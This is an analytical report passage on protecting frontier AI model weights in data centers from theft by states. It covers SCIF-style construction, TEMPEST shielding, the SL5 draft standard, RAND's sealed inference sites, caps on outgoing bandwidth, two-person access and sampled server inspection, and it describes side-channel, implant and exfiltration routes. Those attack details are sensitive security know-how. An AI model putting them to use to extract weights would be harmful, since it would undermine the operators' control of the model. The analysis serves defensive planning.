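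Thiergart supports much stronger security but thinks the government's usual methods won't work for AI companies. She argues that the strictest compartmentalization would slow research too much, that security clearances take too long, and that few engineers would agree to move to a remote site. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the companies' leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense.

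Hiring rules are a further problem because OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many foreign nationals, and China supplies much of the world's best AI talent. At ISL5, RAND would limit some insights to people with clearance from a single country, which could exclude many of the researchers who produced them. Thiergart would instead create new ways to vet anyone willing to work for the American side.

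Suspicion can also spread without a formal rule. Some Trump administration officials already describe Chinese employees at technology companies as a security risk. Two days after Alfozan's arrest, the conservative site HotAir ran an article headlined *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* (Sexton, 2026). Researchers who expect their colleagues to distrust them may leave, or may hesitate to report an approach by a foreign service for fear that the report will count against them. Nationality is also a poor test of loyalty. Edward Lee Howard, whom American accounts blame for the loss of the Moscow cable tap, was an American whom the CIA had vetted.

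## Proposed physical defenses for AI data centers

RAND's strictest level of protection for research secrets requires facilities that meet SCIF standards, and the most detailed plan for protecting AI data centers starts from the same standards. The US government wrote those standards mainly for spaces where people read, talk and use computers, so they suit a company's offices better than a hall with thousands of servers.

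### What the government's rules stop

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes the rules for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), known as ICD 705. One purpose of the rules is to let all 17 parts of the US intelligence community accept one another's facilities, according to a presentation by the Society of American Military Engineers (SAME, 2024). The rules leave a lot to judgment. One SCIF may be only a physically secured room, while another also has soundproofing and radio shielding, according to In Compliance Magazine, a trade publication. An accrediting officer and a site security manager assess the risk, and a TEMPEST specialist advises on the shielding. The factors include the building's purpose and location, according to the magazine.

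The table shows what the main measures stop. Most of them appear in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which adapts the government's rules to AI companies.

| Measure | What it stops | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Walls, floor and ceiling without gaps, with soundproofing | Unseen entry, and listening from the next room | A recorder that someone carries in |
| Alarms, with guards arriving within 5 or 15 minutes | A break-in while the room is empty | Anyone with permission to enter |
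| Two interlocking doors at each entrance | An intruder who follows an employee in | A recruited employee |
| Radio shielding and filtered power | Reading emanations, and radio links to implants | Data leaving by cable or in a pocket |
| A ban on wireless devices, cameras and microphones | Phones and meeting equipment that a hacker controls | A hidden recorder |
| Hardened, alarmed conduits for cables | A tap between buildings | A tap inside either building |
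| Controlled construction | Bugs in the walls and floors | Devices that arrive later |
| Inspected equipment | Servers or cables altered in shipment | Implants the inspectors don't recognize |

Controlling construction and inspecting equipment address the problems the United States had in Moscow with its new embassy building and its typewriters. Before work on a SCIF begins, officials write a construction security plan that covers who may work on the site and how to protect the building materials.

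TEMPEST protection combines distance with shielding. A data center on a large fenced site can keep eavesdroppers farther away than an office in a city can, so it may need less shielding. The SL5 draft leaves open how strict the requirements should be for AI sites.

For racks that handle the most sensitive models, the draft requires an NSA specification that reduces radio signals by 100 decibels between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz. In terms of power, that is a factor of

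10^(100/10) = 10 billion.

Shielding that reduces a signal by 100 decibels weakens it as much as moving the receiver from 1 meter away to 100 kilometers away, by the inverse-square law. An eavesdropper who tried to compensate by averaging would need 10 billion times as many recordings. The shielded frequencies include the 5-gigahertz signals that ModelSpy used to identify a model's architecture.

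Ordinary SCIF construction does not achieve this much shielding, according to In Compliance Magazine. A company that followed only SCIF construction rules would therefore lack the shielding the SL5 draft requires around its racks. Openings for power, cooling and doors can also weaken the shield.

### A sealed site for a finished model

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites for inference (running a finished model to answer questions). RAND designed them to meet SL5, which assumes an OC5 attacker.

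The design divides the site's systems into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, which are links that can physically carry data in only one direction. An optical version has a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other. Answers have to leave the site, so the design presumably needs separate one-way paths for questions and answers. An attacker who gets a malicious question in can't receive stolen data back along the same path. But he could try to hide the data in the answers, so the site also has to control what answers can contain.

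RAND's proposal relies on simple components with few features and on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a design does only what its specification allows. A proof about the design cannot rule out a chip that somebody adds later, so the site still needs to control deliveries and keep most people away from the machines.

RAND says companies or governments can build such sites today with proven technology. In 2024 it considered SL5 out of reach, but the new proposal covers a much narrower job. The sites would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted entry. Developers training a new model could hardly work this way, because they change their software constantly. RAND recommends the sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also calls for detailed design and prototypes, so its claim that the technology is ready is still untested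 in a complete building.

### A protected site for developing models

The SL5 draft addresses the harder problem of securing a company that is still developing its models. This preliminary version, dated March 2026, comes from the SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart co-leads. The task force's participants include AI company decision-makers, data center operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

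The draft also assumes OC5 attackers. Its main example is a company that has almost automated its AI research and benefits more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. Such a company could disconnect the model from the internet more easily than one whose business depends on a public chatbot.

All computers that can access protected information would be on an air-gapped network, inside "Red Zones" that follow SCIF-style rules. The network could include offices in a city such as San Francisco. Model weights would stay in smaller "Weight Enclaves," where machines run only code that staff have tested and digitally signed. Researchers could try out unreviewed code elsewhere on the network.

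Data traveling between buildings would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one device would not expose the data. Any cable carrying traffic from a Weight Enclave out of a Red Zone would also need a hardened, alarmed conduit. Standard SCIF rules require such a conduit only for unencrypted traffic.

The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The draft therefore concentrates on work that takes years, such as constructing buildings and designing chips. It contains no cost estimate and omits many routine controls, which the task force plans to add later from existing government standards.

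### Plans for a government standard

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends a security standard for AI data centers but does not design a facility. It draws on 21 experts and names China and Russia as likely attackers. The standard would begin with current best practices and later add protection against the most capable states. Governments could require it when they buy computing services or approve chip exports. Asher Brass Gershovich co-wrote this report and is the first-named author of RAND's report on algorithmic insights, so the two are not fully independent.

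IAPS considers three dangers neglected: side channels, hardware that attackers alter before installation, and the transfer of weights out of the building. It suspects that current AI chips have poor protection against side channels, but outside researchers have trouble checking because the designs are secret. Other standards don't fill this gap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* examines where the assumptions of widely used security standards fail at sites that train leading models.

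IAPS suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write the standard with its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July 2026, NIST and the center published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). The draft covers threats ranging from ordinary criminals to states, but only in the computing environment. It leaves the site's perimeter, buildings, power and cooling controls, supply chain and staff to a related project.

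The draft is therefore of limited use against close access. Its most relevant warning is about altered firmware, including firmware in management controllers. It recommends confidential computing and hardware that checks software before running it, and mentions that some high-security sites could limit the speed of their outside connections. In late August, NIST (2026) still listed only the draft. NIST accepted comments until September 25 and was unlikely to publish a final version before considering them.

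| Proposal | Attacker assumed | Main physical measures | Status | Cost or schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's inference sites | Most capable states | Separate systems, one-way links, restricted entry | Design strategy, August 2026 | No cost in the summary; buildable today, according to RAND |
| *SL5 Standard for AI Security* | OC5 | SCIF-style zones, shielded racks, capped connections, protected chips | Preliminary draft, March 2026 | No cost; ready by 2028 or 2029 |
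| IAPS's proposed standard | States such as China and Russia | Protection against side channels and altered hardware | Policy recommendation | No cost in the summary; phases without dates |
| SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson | Criminals, industrial spies and states | Few, because buildings are outside its scope | Draft, July 2026 | None |

### Capping the data that leaves

A company can't be sure of finding every implant, so the SL5 draft also tries to limit how much data an implant could steal. Hardware at the edge of a Weight Enclave would cap the outgoing data rate, which would limit a theft even if nobody noticed it.

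For a model with N weights of b bytes each, the highest rate that makes a thief wait at least T seconds is

r = 8 × N × b / T

If the model has a trillion one-byte weights and the company wants the theft to take at least 10 years, the cap is about 25 kilobits per second. At 32 bits for a typical four-character token, that allows roughly 800 tokens a second, enough for about 16 chats at 50 tokens a second each. Compression would help, but the limit would still be far too low for a popular chatbot.

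It is more practical for internal research, where the model may produce a lot of text but only the result has to leave. The draft suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning, combining results before sending them, or sending out a plan for less sensitive models to carry out.

The SL5 draft would make it harder to train one model at several sites. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects distant data centers with dedicated fiber so they can train models together. Under the draft, each Weight Enclave would have to stay within one facility, and staff would carry larger transfers between facilities on encrypted drives. The task force isn't sure whether training could work this way.

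A cap also limits only the data sent over the capped connection. A radio implant or a drive in someone's pocket would bypass it, so the plan also needs shielding and controlled exits. If ten sites hold the same model, a thief with access to all of them could copy a different tenth from each and finish ten times sooner. The cap barely slows the theft of a key or a training method.

### Protecting the chips and the people near them

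Large models run on many chips, which exchange data over connections that someone could tap. The SL5 draft requires AI chips to encrypt this traffic themselves, so a tap would capture only scrambled data. Encryption can't protect the computation itself, because methods for computing on encrypted weights are still too slow for large models, according to Anthropic's paper on confidential computing.

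The memory beside an AI chip is harder to reach than the memory targeted in the 2025 interposer attacks. Guo and Tomlinson note that manufacturers build this high-bandwidth memory into the same package as the chip, so an attacker can't simply insert a board under a removable module. But current AI chips fall short of the SL5 draft, which calls for chips that keep the rest of the server out of their memory without the main processor's help, and that detect tampering, at which point they could erase their secrets.

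Two-person access means nobody can be alone near the machines. If a foreign service has recruited 1 technician in 100, the chance that both people in a random pair are recruits is about 1 in 10,000. The chance is higher if recruits can arrange their shifts, so general government guidance quoted in the draft suggests rotating these duties. Two-person access would have made it harder to plant the State Department bug.

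Tamper-evident racks use seals that are hard to replace, so staff can see if someone has opened a rack. But Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, so a broken seal will usually be the result of a routine repair. Staff would have to match each broken seal to a repair record that names the people who did the work.

### Inspecting a sample of the servers

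The NSA took weeks to examine one embassy's equipment in 1984. A company that buys 10,000 servers might instead take some apart at random and compare them with a known design. If the shipment contains N servers, K of them altered, and inspectors examine n, their chance of picking at least one altered server is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − n/N)^K

If 100 of the 10,000 servers (1 percent) are altered and the company inspects 300 at random, the chance that it inspects at least one altered server is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95 percent. That chance falls quickly if the attacker alters fewer machines.

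| Altered servers | Chance of picking at least one in a sample of 300 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

These figures are correct only if inspectors recognize every altered server they examine. If they miss half of them, the 95 percent falls to about 78 percent.

Sampling therefore helps against an attacker who alters machines in bulk at a factory, as Bloomberg alleged in the Supermicro dispute. It does little against interdiction of a few chosen servers, and one altered server may be enough to steal a key. The company also has to pick the sample after delivery, or someone in the supply chain could send clean machines to the inspectors.

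A better plan might be to inspect a random sample of machines, plus every machine that will store keys or control access to the weights. Firmware is easier to check because software can verify it on all 10,000 servers. The SL5 draft calls for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterward, using methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. It doesn't specify how many machines to inspect.

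### What the government and companies have committed to

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. The NIST draft responds to that call, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Private companies may follow the draft voluntarily. On September 1, 2026, NIST also recommended ways to make hardware more secure, including components that buyers can verify and government purchasing requirements that encourage their use. Both documents are steps toward a standard, but neither requires AI companies to protect their buildings.

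The companies' involvement in SL5 also falls short of a commitment. The SL5 draft lists OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer as contributors, but states that a listing doesn't imply agreement with all of it. The task force says it aims to give companies the option of SL5. Anthropic's paper on confidential computing, written with the security company Irregular, sets out design principles but doesn't commit the company to using them at every site. The firmer public commitments in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reach only SL3.

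Congress has passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and IAPS wants the Department of Homeland Security to apply it to AI data centers. When IAPS wrote its report, most AI companies had no duty to report incidents. OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it believed the attacker had no link to a foreign government. A reporting duty could help other companies look for the method used in a reported attack, though it would not stop a spy.

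Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to develop secure hardware, software and facilities and to improve personnel security. Like the task force, Nevo wants the United States to have the option of SL5 in case it becomes strategically important.

### Cost, heat and vetting

Critics can reasonably doubt that rules for secure rooms will work at a site that uses a gigawatt of power. If a rack draws 100 kilowatts, such a site could have almost 10,000 racks, so every extra $10,000 per rack adds nearly $100 million. IAPS says companies plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, most of it on AI data centers. Shielding may therefore be affordable, but nobody can be sure without a price for the whole system.

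Heat may be as much of a problem as cost. It was a problem for Bell's shielded cipher machine, and a modern AI rack produces far more of it. Liquid cooling helps because pipes can carry heat out through small openings, but engineers still have to keep those openings from leaking signals.

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes enclosing racks or groups of racks so that, apart from monitored optical links, data could leak in or out only on the order of kilobits per second. At 1 kilobit per second, stealing a trillion-byte model would take about 250 years, but stealing a 256-bit key would take about a quarter of a second. MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues that the price of components is not an obstacle, but that argument does not cover the cost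 of monitoring the enclosures or repairing machines inside them.

Staffing two-person repairs may cost less than expected. If a site needs one repair an hour and each takes an hour, one pair must always be on duty, which takes 336 hours of work a week, or eight or nine full-time employees. Sites with many simultaneous failures would need more. Sites that rely on outside technicians would also need more, because the SL5 draft requires a fully vetted employee to escort them.

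The larger difficulty is whether private vetting can identify someone who works for a foreign service. The draft acknowledges that companies may need the government's help. It does not settle how to screen foreign citizens or how much monitoring state privacy laws allow. A company's own security chief would certify its facilities, which would give outsiders less assurance than a government inspection would.

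Chip development could delay the plan further. The SL5 draft says companies must agree on security features with chipmakers before a design goes into production, but it leaves open whether suitable chips will be ready in time. Sometimes the rules have to change to suit the available equipment. In 2012 ODNI dropped an encryption standard from the SCIF specifications because commercial alarm systems could not meet it.

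### Whether spies would use an easier route

Most attackers would use a stolen password or recruit an employee before they tried to read signals leaking from a chip. Keeping criminals from logging in to servers is therefore a better first use of a company's security budget than shielded racks.

But as AI companies improve their network security, states may turn to close access, as the GRU allegedly did. Many of the proposed measures also protect against other attacks. The bandwidth cap limits hackers as well as implants, and two-person access makes theft by an employee harder.

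Physical defenses are difficult to time because a company has to decide on walls and chip features years before it needs them, whereas it can add a second login factor in weeks. IAPS argues that companies will underinvest because some of the harm from a theft falls on national security rather than on them. That is a good argument for a government standard or subsidy, but a weaker one for building every site to SL5, since many sites will never hold a model that a state would spend $1 billion to steal.

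### Sites that already exist

IAPS says that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only option. An owner can add guards and rack enclosures to an existing site and slow its outside connections, but can't add tamper protection to chips already in the racks or know for certain what construction crews left inside the walls.

One compromise is to protect only part of a site and keep the most valuable weights there. The SL5 draft leaves open whether a Weight Enclave needs its own racks, room or building. If separate racks were enough, many existing sites could probably be adapted. If the enclave needed its own building, a company might do better to build a smaller, new site, like those RAND proposes for inference.

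New data centers can also have security that doesn't work. Security Industry Association (2025) reports that some opened before their perimeter systems were working. Other operators discovered that installers had mounted cameras intended for facial recognition too high, at 18 feet.
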